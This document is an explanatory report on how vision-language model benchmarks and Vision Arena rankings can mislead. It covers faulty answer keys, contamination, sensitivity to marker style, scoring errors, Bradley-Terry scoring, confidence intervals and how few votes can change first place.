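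Reusing old questions spreads the problem from one benchmark to another. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) lists MMBench, MathVista, AI2D and MMMU as the sources of 1,007 of MMStar's 1,500 questions. The OpenVLM Leaderboard's default average includes all four benchmarks as well as MMStar. A model that memorised those four would probably also score higher on MMStar, and that result would look like independent confirmation of the others.

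### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, and some questions have more than one defensible answer. Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors usually start with the ones that models get wrong.

Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions, out of 23,250, that none of 12 models answered correctly. Human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of the 695 were defective. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions in MMStar, or 8.9% of the benchmark, on which every readable answer was the same wrong option.

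Models often make the same mistake, so the 8.9% figure is not a label error rate. When two of the three models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 questions candidates for human review.

Joshi and colleagues collected the questions that all their models failed and asked GPT-5.2 to check the answer key. They then removed every question that it judged wrong, ambiguous or too blurred to answer. The results differ enormously between datasets:

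| Dataset | Questions | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, driving | 5,004 | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 17.2% |
| OCRBench v2 | 10,000 | 5.3% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 4.2% |
| DocVQA (questions on documents) | 5,349 | 0.04% |

The figure for MMMU-Pro is almost certainly too high to be an error rate. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.6% on the benchmark. If Vals AI used the same 1,730 questions, the model's answers differed from the key on about 163 of them, so they must have matched it on at least 257 of the 420 that Joshi and colleagues removed. The model may have memorised some wrong answers, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2, which was instructed to reject a question when in doubt, rejected many valid questions that were just too hard for small models. Joshi and colleagues accept this risk because they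 had plenty of questions to spare.

Even a modest error rate makes small gaps near the top hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark has a share *e* of wrong labels. A model answers a share *a* of the correctly labelled questions correctly, and it happens to match the key on a share *m* of the wrongly labelled ones. Its score is then

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Wrong labels can put a less accurate model ahead of a more accurate one. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions (5%) have wrong labels. Model A gets 98% of the 950 correctly labeled questions right (931) and matches 5 of the wrong labels, so it scores 93.6%. Model B gets only 96% of the correctly labeled questions right (912) but matches 30 of the wrong labels, so it scores 94.2%. Model B could match that many wrong labels by misreading the images in the same way as the person who wrote the answer key, or by having seen the key in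 training.

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, two equally good models could in principle differ by up to 5 points, and a model that never matched a wrong label could not score above 95%. Models tend to share their errors, so a 5-point gap is unlikely in practice, but a gap of 1 or 2 points is quite possible. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, where one point is about 17 questions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89% and Gemini 4 Argon scores 88%. Without a corrected answer key, that table gives a buyer no good reason to prefer one of these models to another.

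### Changes in presentation

A benchmark's designers also make many small choices about how a question looks. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) studied questions about marked points in an image. In the relative depth task, the model has to decide which of two points, labeled A and B, is closer to the camera. In the semantic correspondence task, the model has to match a marked point in one image to a point in a second image, such as the same part of an animal.

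They tested nine models:

- four commercial ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o)
- five that anyone can download (InternVL3-8B, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B)

The questions came from BLINK, a widely used benchmark with only about 100 questions per task, and from VPBench, a much larger set that Feng and colleagues built from two existing datasets.

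The default marker was a small red circle with a label above it. Feng and colleagues drew 16 other versions, which changed the colour, shape, circle size, text size, label position, or the labels themselves (1 and 2 instead of A and B). Accuracy changed by up to 21%, although the images and right answers stayed the same. On VPBench's depth task, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and lost to it with blue ones. Smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's score on the correspondence task by more than 10 points and moved it from third place to sixth. The label's size and position generally mattered more than colour or shape, and no marker was best for every model.

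To check whether these results were due to a small sample, they repeatedly drew random sets of questions and compared each model's accuracy on the same questions under two markers. For every model, at least one marker made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

The most striking example involves InternVL3-8B, a small downloadable model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on BLINK's depth task.

| Marker | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-8B |
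|---|---|---|
| Default | 77.65% (tied 2nd) | 76.47% (tied 4th) |
| Larger label text | 76.47% (5th) | 77.65% (tied 3rd) |
| Square instead of circle | 84.71% (2nd) | 63.53% (8th) |

Larger text put the small model above the big one. The scores fit a test of 85 questions, however, so each model moved by a single answer, which is no evidence that InternVL3-8B is better at judging depth. The square marker had a much larger effect. InternVL3-8B lost 11 answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6. (The paper's introduction credits the square with lifting InternVL3-8B, but its detailed results show the opposite.)

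The choice of questions could reorder the models even when the marker stayed the same. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from VPBench, and the rankings varied considerably between sets. They varied much less on MME, an older benchmark that depends more on knowledge. This is partly because sampling error depends on a model's accuracy. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard error of 5 points, while one at 90% has a standard error of 3 points.

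JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, had a similar effect. Feng and colleagues compared the default setting with quality levels of 70, 80 and 90, which people can barely tell apart. Model rankings changed noticeably on BLINK's depth task, but on MME only one pair of models swapped places.

A ranking deserves more trust if it uses a large set of questions, averages over several marker styles, and keeps compression, image size and numerical precision the same for every model. Feng and colleagues also want publishers to report confidence intervals and show how ranks change across markers and samples. They recommend treating models with heavily overlapping intervals as tied.

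The stability of MME suggests that this fragility is worst for questions about marked points and fine spatial detail. The study did not test how models read text in documents. Still, if the wholesale firm drew a red box around each total before sending the photograph, the box would also be a marker, so the firm shouldn't assume that all twelve models would respond to it in the same way.

### Errors in reading and judging the replies

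A scoring program can also fail to credit a correct answer. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on training VLMs, reports that the standard rules in VLMEvalKit could not extract an answer from a small share of one model's MMMU replies. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge those replies and scored the rest with the rules.

Such failures tend to affect particular models instead of lowering all scores a little. Degtiarev and colleagues scored the same MMStar replies twice, once with a judge model and once with a program that looks for an option letter. The results were identical for two of their three models. The third, gpt-5-nano, wrote about 10% of its answers as ordinary sentences that the program couldn't read. A leaderboard that counted those replies as wrong could lower gpt-5-nano's score by up to 10 points without changing the other two.

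Open questions leave more room for scoring errors. Yuan and colleagues found scoring programs that rejected correct answers because of a synonym, an equivalent formula or a rounded number. On the delivery notes, "1240", "1,240.00" and "€1,240" could all express the same correct total, but a program that compares characters would accept only one.

People who check benchmarks make such mistakes too. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key, which hid most of the suspicious labels. It found only 12, while the corrected version found 134.

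### Repairs and what they cost

Each of these faults has a repair, but none of the repairs is free.

| Fault | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answerable without the image | Remove those that text-only models get right | Fewer questions, and the filter needs repeating as models improve |
| Contamination | Write new questions regularly, or keep the test private | Scores from different dates are hard to compare, and outsiders can't check a private test |
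| Wrong or ambiguous labels | Have experts review suspicious questions | Expert time, and the loss of some valid hard questions |
| Sensitivity to presentation | Average over several formats | One full run of the test per format |
| Unreadable replies | Use a judge model where simple rules fail | Extra fees, and the judge model's own errors |

Another way to reduce guessing is to remove the multiple-choice options. When Joshi and colleagues did this with AI2D, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. The drawback is that someone then has to decide whether a free-form answer means the same as the answer key. The researchers used a judge model for this, which added a new source of error.

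Filtering is the best-studied repair. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that text-only models could answer, that nearly every model got right, or that had confirmed defects, leaving 7,262 of the original 23,250. The smaller set saves later users a lot of GPU time, since a single run of one mid-sized model on the full set took 775 hours. But according to the paper, the filtering itself took more than two million model replies, plus human review.

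A smaller test is also less precise. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.9 points on MMStar's 11,607 candidate questions, but about ±2.5 points on the final 1,500. Good filtering can make up for this by keeping the questions that separate models best. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the gap between the top five and bottom five models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points after filtering.

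For someone choosing a model, changes in ranking matter more than changes in scores. Here the repairs lowered average scores by 20.3 points but mostly preserved the ranking. The rank correlation between the full and filtered sets was 0.98 across 27 models, and the top four models kept their places. This is the best argument for continuing to use flawed benchmarks as a rough guide.

The high correlation across all 27 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models range from tiny to very large. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a random selection of questions can separate weak models from strong ones, so a high correlation is easy to get. Among the ten best models in Yuan and colleagues' table, the correlation is about 0.92. GPT-5 fell from fifth place to eighth, which would probably matter to a buyer choosing among strong models.

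Private tests protect best against contamination, but they make the other faults harder to find. MMStar and MMMU are public, so outsiders could find suspicious labels in MMStar and count the MMMU questions that need no image. With a private test, a buyer has to trust the publisher to have checked for these faults. The test may not stay entirely private either, because evaluating a commercial model through its maker's API requires sending that company the questions.

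## How a vision arena turns votes into a ranking

An arena doesn't need an answer key, because its visitors supply the questions and judge the answers. The site then has to turn hundreds of thousands of votes, nearly all on different questions, into one score per model.

### From upload to vote

Suppose a clerk at the wholesale firm uploads a photograph of a delivery note to Arena's website and asks for the total. The site uses the same chat window for text and image questions. If the first message includes an image, Arena sends the question to two VLMs; otherwise, it sends the question to language models (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, *VisionArena*, 2024).

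The two answers appear under the labels A and B. The clerk can choose one, call it a tie or, as LMArena explains, decide that neither is good enough. If the clerk asks a follow-up question before voting, the same two models answer it. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote and draws two new models for the next message.

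Only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking, so a vote doesn't count if the visitor picked the two models by name. Arena's *FAQ* also advises visitors to leave out sensitive information, since Arena may share conversations with researchers and model makers. The clerk should therefore use a note that doesn't identify a customer.

Each publicly available model typically has the same chance of being drawn for a battle, though Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows adjustments. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. The other battles can include an unreleased model that its maker is testing under a codename. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it. Two models in Arena's vision table of 6 February 2026 had only 809 and 847 votes, perhaps because later filtering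 removed some.

### Which votes count

The filter for repeated prompts removes the most votes. Without it, a riddle that thousands of people paste into the site would have thousands of times the influence of an ordinary question. Arena counts how often each prompt appears, treats the top 0.5% as over-represented and keeps a limited number of votes on each. In July 2025 this removed about 10% of all votes. Arena doesn't specify whether the same words with a different photograph count as a repeat. If they do, the filter could discard valid votes on short requests such as "Extract the text".

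Arena also discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity. If a visitor asks "What is your name?" and one model replies that it is Gemini, the vote may reflect the visitor's opinion of Google. A language model flags these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

In August 2025, Google's image generator, nicknamed nano-banana, brought many new visitors to Arena's site. Some of them asked for pictures in Vision Arena conversations, where the models could only write text. Votes on the responses to these requests don't measure how well the models read images, so Arena now uses a language model to find and remove them.

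Later that September, Arena began to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude those who vote without regard to the answers. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer would presumably be excluded. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

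In January 2026, Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply the filters more consistently. Rankings changed very little overall, though Arena warned that scores based on few votes might shift more. None of these filters checks whether a voter chose the correct answer, so if the clerk prefers a neatly presented wrong total, that vote counts as much as any other.

### From votes to scores

Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. This gives each competitor a strength, θ, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

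$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

If the strengths are equal, each model has a 50% chance.

Arena finds the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is a row of data with +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B and 0 everywhere else. The outcome *y* is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The program looks for the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible, by minimising

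$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where *p* is the predicted chance that A wins that battle. If a model wins more often than its current strength predicts, the program raises the strength. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats model C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. The odds in each pairing are 1.5 to 1, so the fit gives A odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, of beating C, which is a 69% chance. Arena can rank two models that have never met, as long as battles with other models connect them.

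The basic model does not account for ties. The version Huang and colleagues describe counts a tie as half a win for each model.

Arena then multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds a constant to produce the scores on its site. On the text table that Huang and colleagues studied, the constant was chosen to give Mixtral-8x7B, an old open model, a score of 1,114. The choice is arbitrary and doesn't affect the ranking, so only the difference between two scores on the same table has any meaning. For a difference of *d* points, the higher model's chance of winning is

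$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

This formula also appears in Elo, the chess rating system that Arena originally used. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after every game, so the order of the games matters. The blogger Clayton argues that this suits players whose skill changes, while a language model's ability is more or less constant. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once and has no settings to adjust. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers found Elo rankings depended heavily on how people configured the system. The article recommends Bradley-Terry for large datasets with a similar number of comparisons for each model. Vision Arena's dataset is large, but its votes are spread very unevenly. In February 2026, its seventh-place model had 79,747 votes and its tenth-place model had 1,663.

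### What a difference in score means

On 6 February 2026, Vision Arena listed 94 models, with scores from 1289 down to 883. The formula turns some of the gaps into win rates:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Higher model's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First and second place | 12 | 51.7% |
| First and tenth place | 58 | 58.3% |
| Any two models 100 points apart | 100 | 64.0% |
| First and last place | 406 | 91.2% |

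In 1,000 decided battles between the top two models, the leader should win about 517. A visitor who used both for a week would be unlikely to notice a difference that small. Even the last model on the table should beat the first about once in 11 battles.

If each tie counts as half a win and 30 of every 100 battles are ties, a model with a 64% win rate wins 49 battles and loses 21. It therefore wins 70% of the battles that don't end in a tie.

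A win rate also measures how often voters prefer one model to another, not how accurate either model is. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, but that doesn't mean the leading model reads 64% of delivery notes correctly or makes a certain number fewer errors than the other. Both models might read nearly every note correctly, with voters choosing between them on tone.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

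Arena used to calculate its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of battles at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitting the scores. Repeating this many times (100 in Chou and colleagues' paper) shows how much each score varies. In July 2025, Arena replaced bootstrapping with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. LMArena publishes the code for the new method as a package called Arena-Rank, so anyone can run it on the votes that Arena has released.

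A rough version of the calculation shows how the number of votes matters. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose strengths are already known, the half-width of its 95% interval after *n* battles is about

$$1.96 \times 174 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{680}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the tenth-place model, with 1,663 votes, this gives a margin of 17 points, the same as Arena published. For the seventh-place model, with 79,747 votes, it gives 2.4 points, but Arena published 6. The difference probably comes from uncertainty about the opponents' strengths and the way Arena weights the votes. The seventh-place model has 48 times as many votes as the tenth-place model, and its published interval is about a third as wide.

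Arena calculates the two ends of a model's rank spread from these intervals:

- **Best rank:** 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- **Worst rank:** 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

The tenth-place model, from Moonshot, scored 1231 ± 17, so its interval runs from 1214 to 1248. Only the leader (1280) and the runner-up (1268) have lower limits above 1248, so the Moonshot model's best possible rank is 3. Its worst possible rank is 22, because 21 other models have upper limits above 1214.

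A model's rank can remain uncertain even after many votes. The seventh-place model had nearly 80,000 votes but still had a rank spread of 3 to 10, because several close rivals had much wider score intervals. The leader's rank spread grew from 1–2 in February to 1–4 on 13 March, when two strong new models had joined the table, although its own margin of error had fallen from 9 points to 8.

The rule for calculating the spread is cautious because it assumes that one model's true score is at the bottom of its interval while every rival's is at the top, which is very unlikely. But it is not cautious enough about the intervals themselves. Each has a 5% chance of missing the true score, so with 94 models, four or five would miss on average.

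Arena's advice to treat models as tied if their rank spreads overlap is also too loose. In February, the first-ranked model had a spread of 1 to 2 and the third-ranked had 2 to 9, so they would count as tied, although their score intervals, 1280 to 1298 and 1243 to 1271, don't overlap.

Comparing the intervals is better, though it can still hide a real difference. The second and third models scored 1277 ± 9 and 1257 ± 14, and these intervals overlap by three points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of 9² + 14², or about 17 points. The scores differ by 20 points, so the second model is probably better than the third. For the top two models, the same calculation gives a difference of 12 ± 13 points, so they could easily be equally good.

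### Reweighting the battles

New models have had less time to receive votes, and retired models no longer receive any. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pairing appears, so that the pairings with the most votes don't dominate the scores.

A model can do better against one opponent than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and worse against another. When some pairs of models receive more votes than others, a score calculated without weights would therefore mostly reflect the opponent the model met most often. If the formula were exactly right, uneven vote counts would only make some scores less precise.

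Giving every pairing equal weight widens the confidence intervals. Suppose a model has met one opponent 4,000 times and another 100 times. With equal weighting, each vote in the smaller pairing counts 40 times as much as a vote in the larger one. The 4,100 votes then estimate the model's average win rate against the two opponents only as precisely as about 390 votes split evenly between them.

Arena's intervals widened after the change, and it warned that more models would be tied, especially on tables with few votes per model, such as Vision Arena. Wider intervals in a newer table than in an older one therefore don't necessarily mean the models have become more alike.

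### Votes from direct chats

Many visitors to Arena want to talk to a particular model. In March 2026, the site began converting 10% of these direct chats into battles, in which two randomly chosen models continue the conversation. Arena started counting the votes from these battles on 12 May and gradually added those from the previous two months. The change brought in many more votes and shifted the mix of prompts towards long, difficult requests, coding and detailed instructions.

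Arena found two biases in the new votes. People favoured the model on the left (model A) and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

The second bias could distort a ranking more. If the site places models on the left at random, the first bias helps every model equally often and mainly makes the differences between models look smaller. The second helps a company whose models are already popular, because more of the converted chats would begin with one of its models.

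Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document tables. In a simple form, the corrected model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \delta z + \gamma(s_A - s_B)$$

Here *P* is the chance that A wins, and *z* is 1 for a converted chat and 0 for an ordinary battle. For each model, *s* is 1 if it comes from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates δ, γ and the strengths together from the votes. If δ were 0.1, for example, the left-hand model in an evenly matched pair would win 52.5% of converted chats, and the strengths would no longer include that advantage. Arena uses the same technique for style control, its adjustment for length and formatting.

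Each term corrects only for an average effect. If people who chat with one company's models prefer its style unusually strongly, a single value of γ will remove too little of that company's advantage and too much of everyone else's.

### When the assumptions fail

A Bradley-Terry ranking needs a fair sample of battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena selected proprietary models for battles more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Arena says that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it selects the models. Reweighting can plausibly correct for uneven numbers of battles, but it cannot replace missing votes. A model that retired in February 2026 was never tested on the longer, harder prompts from converted chats, while its successors were, so their scores come from different mixes of questions even if every pairing has the right weight.

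The sample also depends on who visits the site. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the original site, says the site's prompts accurately reflect real-world use. They may well reflect how the public uses a free chatbot, but the wholesale firm needs a model for one narrow job.

The statistical model also assumes that each competitor's strength stays the same. Clayton notes that a provider can change a model behind its API, for example by giving it different instructions or substituting a compressed version that is cheaper to run. The score then averages the two versions. One remedy is to drop the older votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's vision score from votes cast since the start of that month, though it didn't explain why.

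Another assumption is transitivity, which means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should beat C by an even larger margin. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 battles. The best fit gives all three models the same score and wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. This could happen if each model were good at different things, and no single ranking could describe the results. A buyer choosing between two models would do better to look at their battles against each other, if there were enough.

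Finally, the battles have to connect all the models. If no chain of battles links one group of models to another, the votes can't determine the gap between the groups, because adding 100 points to every score in one group would leave the fit unchanged. A model that has won every battle causes a similar problem, because the fit always improves when its score is raised.

A weak connection between models can distort the ranking even when the ranking can still be computed. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tested this by deleting the most influential model, along with all its battles, from several datasets. In a set of 57,477 text votes, 28 of the remaining models changed places, one by ten ranks. In a set of about 30,000 vision votes, the deletion removed 14% of the battles, but only two models swapped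 places. The effect was generally larger for models with many connections to others.

Arena avoids the worst of this by keeping retired models' battles in the calculation, even when those models no longer appear in the table. But newer models can't be matched against retired ones, so comparisons between the two groups depend on models that stayed long enough to be matched against both.

### How few votes can change first place

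Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that contributed most and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed.

A surprising result has the most influence. When one loss is removed, a model's score rises by roughly

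$$174 \times \frac{p}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where *p* is the chance it had of winning that battle, and the sum covers all its battles. For a model with 2,000 evenly matched battles, the sum is 500. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises its score by about 0.17 points, but removing a loss that it had a 90% chance of avoiding raises it by 0.31.

Removing two votes from a public set of Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13b, in 43rd place, and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, in 45th. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. These are two versions of the same model, so they were practically tied to begin with.

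Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a similar test and also counted how many votes would need to be reversed instead of removed. Reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, so it usually takes fewer reversals than removals.

| Dataset | Total votes | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
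| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two teams' numbers differ, sometimes greatly. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, and the teams may have handled ties differently. Even the higher figure for Vision Arena is 0.17% of its votes. In Chou and colleagues' analysis of this dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp led GPT-4o by 8 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.2%.

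MT-Bench held up much better. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, and a ranking with fewer models is less likely to have two that are almost equal at the top.

These tests describe the worst case. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 text votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved, so a few careless visitors are unlikely to decide which model comes first. The tests mainly confirm that a small lead is weak evidence, which a careful reader could already see from the confidence intervals.

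Results that take the intervals into account are harder to overturn, though not very hard. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing four votes was enough to swap the models in 14th and 15th place on Vision Arena. To push the lower model's whole interval above the other's, they had to remove 43 votes or reverse 33, about 0.1% of the total.

In February 2026, Vision Arena had 22 times as many votes as the set that both teams tested, but new models near the top still had only a few thousand each. The leader was 12 points ahead of the runner-up. By the formula above, if all votes had equal weight, removing roughly 200 of the runner-up's losses, or about 2% of its 9,175 votes, would overturn that lead.

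An attacker would be more likely to add false votes than to delete real ones. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many forged votes each lead could withstand, using about 1.8 million text votes on 129 models. The clearest leads could withstand about 2,000. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo could withstand 345 when tested alone, or 225 under a stricter test of all 16,512 ordered pairs of models at once. For the closest pairs, the method could not guarantee the lead at all.

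Huang and colleagues suggest that arenas ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that don't separate models, and send specialised questions to people who can judge them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues propose that an arena collect more votes or delay an update when a few battles could change the result. In their experiments, extra votes helped slowly, with twelve well-chosen battles narrowing a model's interval by less than 1%.

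## What arena voters ask and what they reward

An arena score depends on what users ask and what they like in an answer. The fullest public record of both for questions about images is VisionArena, a dataset of about 230,000 conversations that Chou and colleagues collected on Chatbot Arena from February to September 2024. In 200,000 of them, a user talked to a VLM directly, and the other 30,000 are battles.

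The models in the dataset, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, so its rankings can't help anyone choose a model today. Voters' habits have probably changed more slowly than the models have.

### The questions

The conversations came from about 73,000 users. Chou and colleagues think most of these users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology, judging by their languages and questions. English accounts for 62% of the battles, Russian for 11%, Chinese for 8% and Vietnamese for 5%. Users could discuss only one image per conversation, and most asked a single question about it.

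Gemini 1.5 Flash, a VLM, sorted the prompts into eight categories. A prompt can belong to several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of direct chats | Share of battles |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in the image | 70% | 61% |
| Diagrams and charts | 31% | 24% |
| Homework and exam questions | 31% | 18% |
| Captioning (a general description) | 11% | 17% |
| Humour | 6% | 12% |
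| Coding | 12% | 10% |
| Creative writing | 5% | 7% |
| Recognising objects, places or people | 3% | 6% |

The category in the first row includes any question that needs some of the text in the picture, such as a request to explain a meme, so it is less relevant to the wholesale firm's delivery notes than it looks. Of the battles in this category, 32% also involve a diagram, 25% homework and 13% humour. Chou and colleagues grouped 50,000 English chats by topic. The largest group, solving maths problems, made up 5.7% of the chats, and extracting handwritten text made up about 1.3%.

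Direct chats contain more homework and diagrams than battles do, and fewer captions, jokes and stories. Chou and colleagues suspect that people use direct chat to get free help with daily tasks from paid models. People who open battles may be more interested in seeing what the models can do. In 2024 the ranking counted only battles, where humour was about twice as common as in direct chats. Arena has counted votes from converted direct chats since May 2026, which should have shifted the mix somewhat towards practical work.

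Chou and colleagues name medicine, geospatial work (such as reading maps and satellite images) and visual assistance as underrepresented among arena voters' questions. A charity looking for a model to describe a street to a blind person, one of the more important uses of a VLM, would therefore learn little from these votes.

### How far voters agree with experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chou and colleagues sampled up to five English battles for each pair of models and asked four PhD students which answer they preferred. This produced 516 expert labels. The team then fitted scores to these labels and compared them with the scores from the public's votes. The correlation was 0.88, and the rank correlation was 0.87.

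These figures are high, but the 17 models' public scores ranged from 867 to 1210, and almost any sensible judge would rank the top models above the bottom ones. The expert scores were also imprecise. With 516 labels, each model appears in only about 60 battles, and the rough formula for evenly matched models gives a margin of nearly 90 points either way. The test can show that voters and experts agree on which models are good and which are poor, but not whether they would agree on the order of two models 20 points apart, which is the kind of difference a buyer usually considers.

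Chou and colleagues also compared individual user votes with labels from three experts on 100 battles. When both picked a winner, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. With ties included, the figures fall to 56% and 59%. With so few battles, a gap of three or five points could easily be chance, so a user's vote seems to be about as good a guide to an expert's preference as another expert's vote.

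*WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a smaller arena, where users' votes on 100 battles agreed with those of two experts 72.5% of the time on average.

None of this shows that the winning answers were correct. The PhD students were also giving their preferences, so they and the public could have preferred the same wrong answer. Chou and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to measure human preferences, not factual accuracy, and regard it as a complement to tests with an answer key.

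Wu and Aji tested this weakness on text answers in *Style Over Substance*. They added flaws to machine-written answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The problem is probably smaller when the voter can easily check the answer. A clerk who uploads a delivery note can see whether the model read the total correctly, but a student who uploads a physics problem may not know which of two confident solutions is right. So votes on plain transcription may track accuracy better than votes on homework, although VisionArena has no answer key to test this.

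Voters could also reject both answers, and did in 19% of battles. Chou and colleagues class these votes as a kind of tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, two models that both misread a note affect the ranking in the same way as two that both read it correctly. A buyer can't learn from the scores whether any of the models is good enough.

### Length and style control

Voters tend to prefer longer answers, and style control is Arena's attempt to remove that preference from the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. They add four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for the length of the answers and for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text:

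$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}$$

Here *P* is the chance that A wins, θ is a model's strength, and *f* is a count, such as the number of tokens in an answer. Each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. (The features may then need rescaling so that their γ values can be compared.)

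The regression can separate the γ values from the strengths because the length of a model's answers varies from battle to battle. If models win more often when their answer is longer, γ for length goes up, and the model strengths account only for the rest.

Suppose model A leads model B by 40 points without style control, and A typically writes 300 tokens where B writes 100. The difference in length divided by the combined length is 200/400, or 0.5. If γ for length were 0.6, length alone would add 0.3 to A's log-odds of winning, or about 52 points. With style control, A would be about 12 points behind B.

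Li and colleagues found that length was the main factor in votes on text answers and that formatting mattered much less. Chou and colleagues found the same for images, but the effect of length varied widely between categories.

| Category | Voter rejected both answers | Effect of length (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 31% | 0.19 |
| Coding | 29% | 0.20 |
| Diagrams | 26% | 0.20 |
| Recognition | 22% | 0.17 |
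| Reading text | 21% | 0.25 |
| Humour | 18% | 0.30 |
| Creative writing | 14% | 0.36 |
| Captioning | 11% | 0.46 |

The two columns rank the categories in nearly opposite order, with a rank correlation of about −0.85. Chou and colleagues suggest that most models can describe a picture acceptably, so voters who find nothing wrong with either caption choose on style. The same explanation would fit the rest of the table. On homework, for example, a visible failure more often decides the vote.

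The figure for reading text is close to the overall 0.27, so length sways voters there too. The ideal answer for the wholesale firm is a single number. A model that adds two paragraphs about the supplier and the condition of the paper might well win arena votes but be a nuisance when the firm does its accounts.

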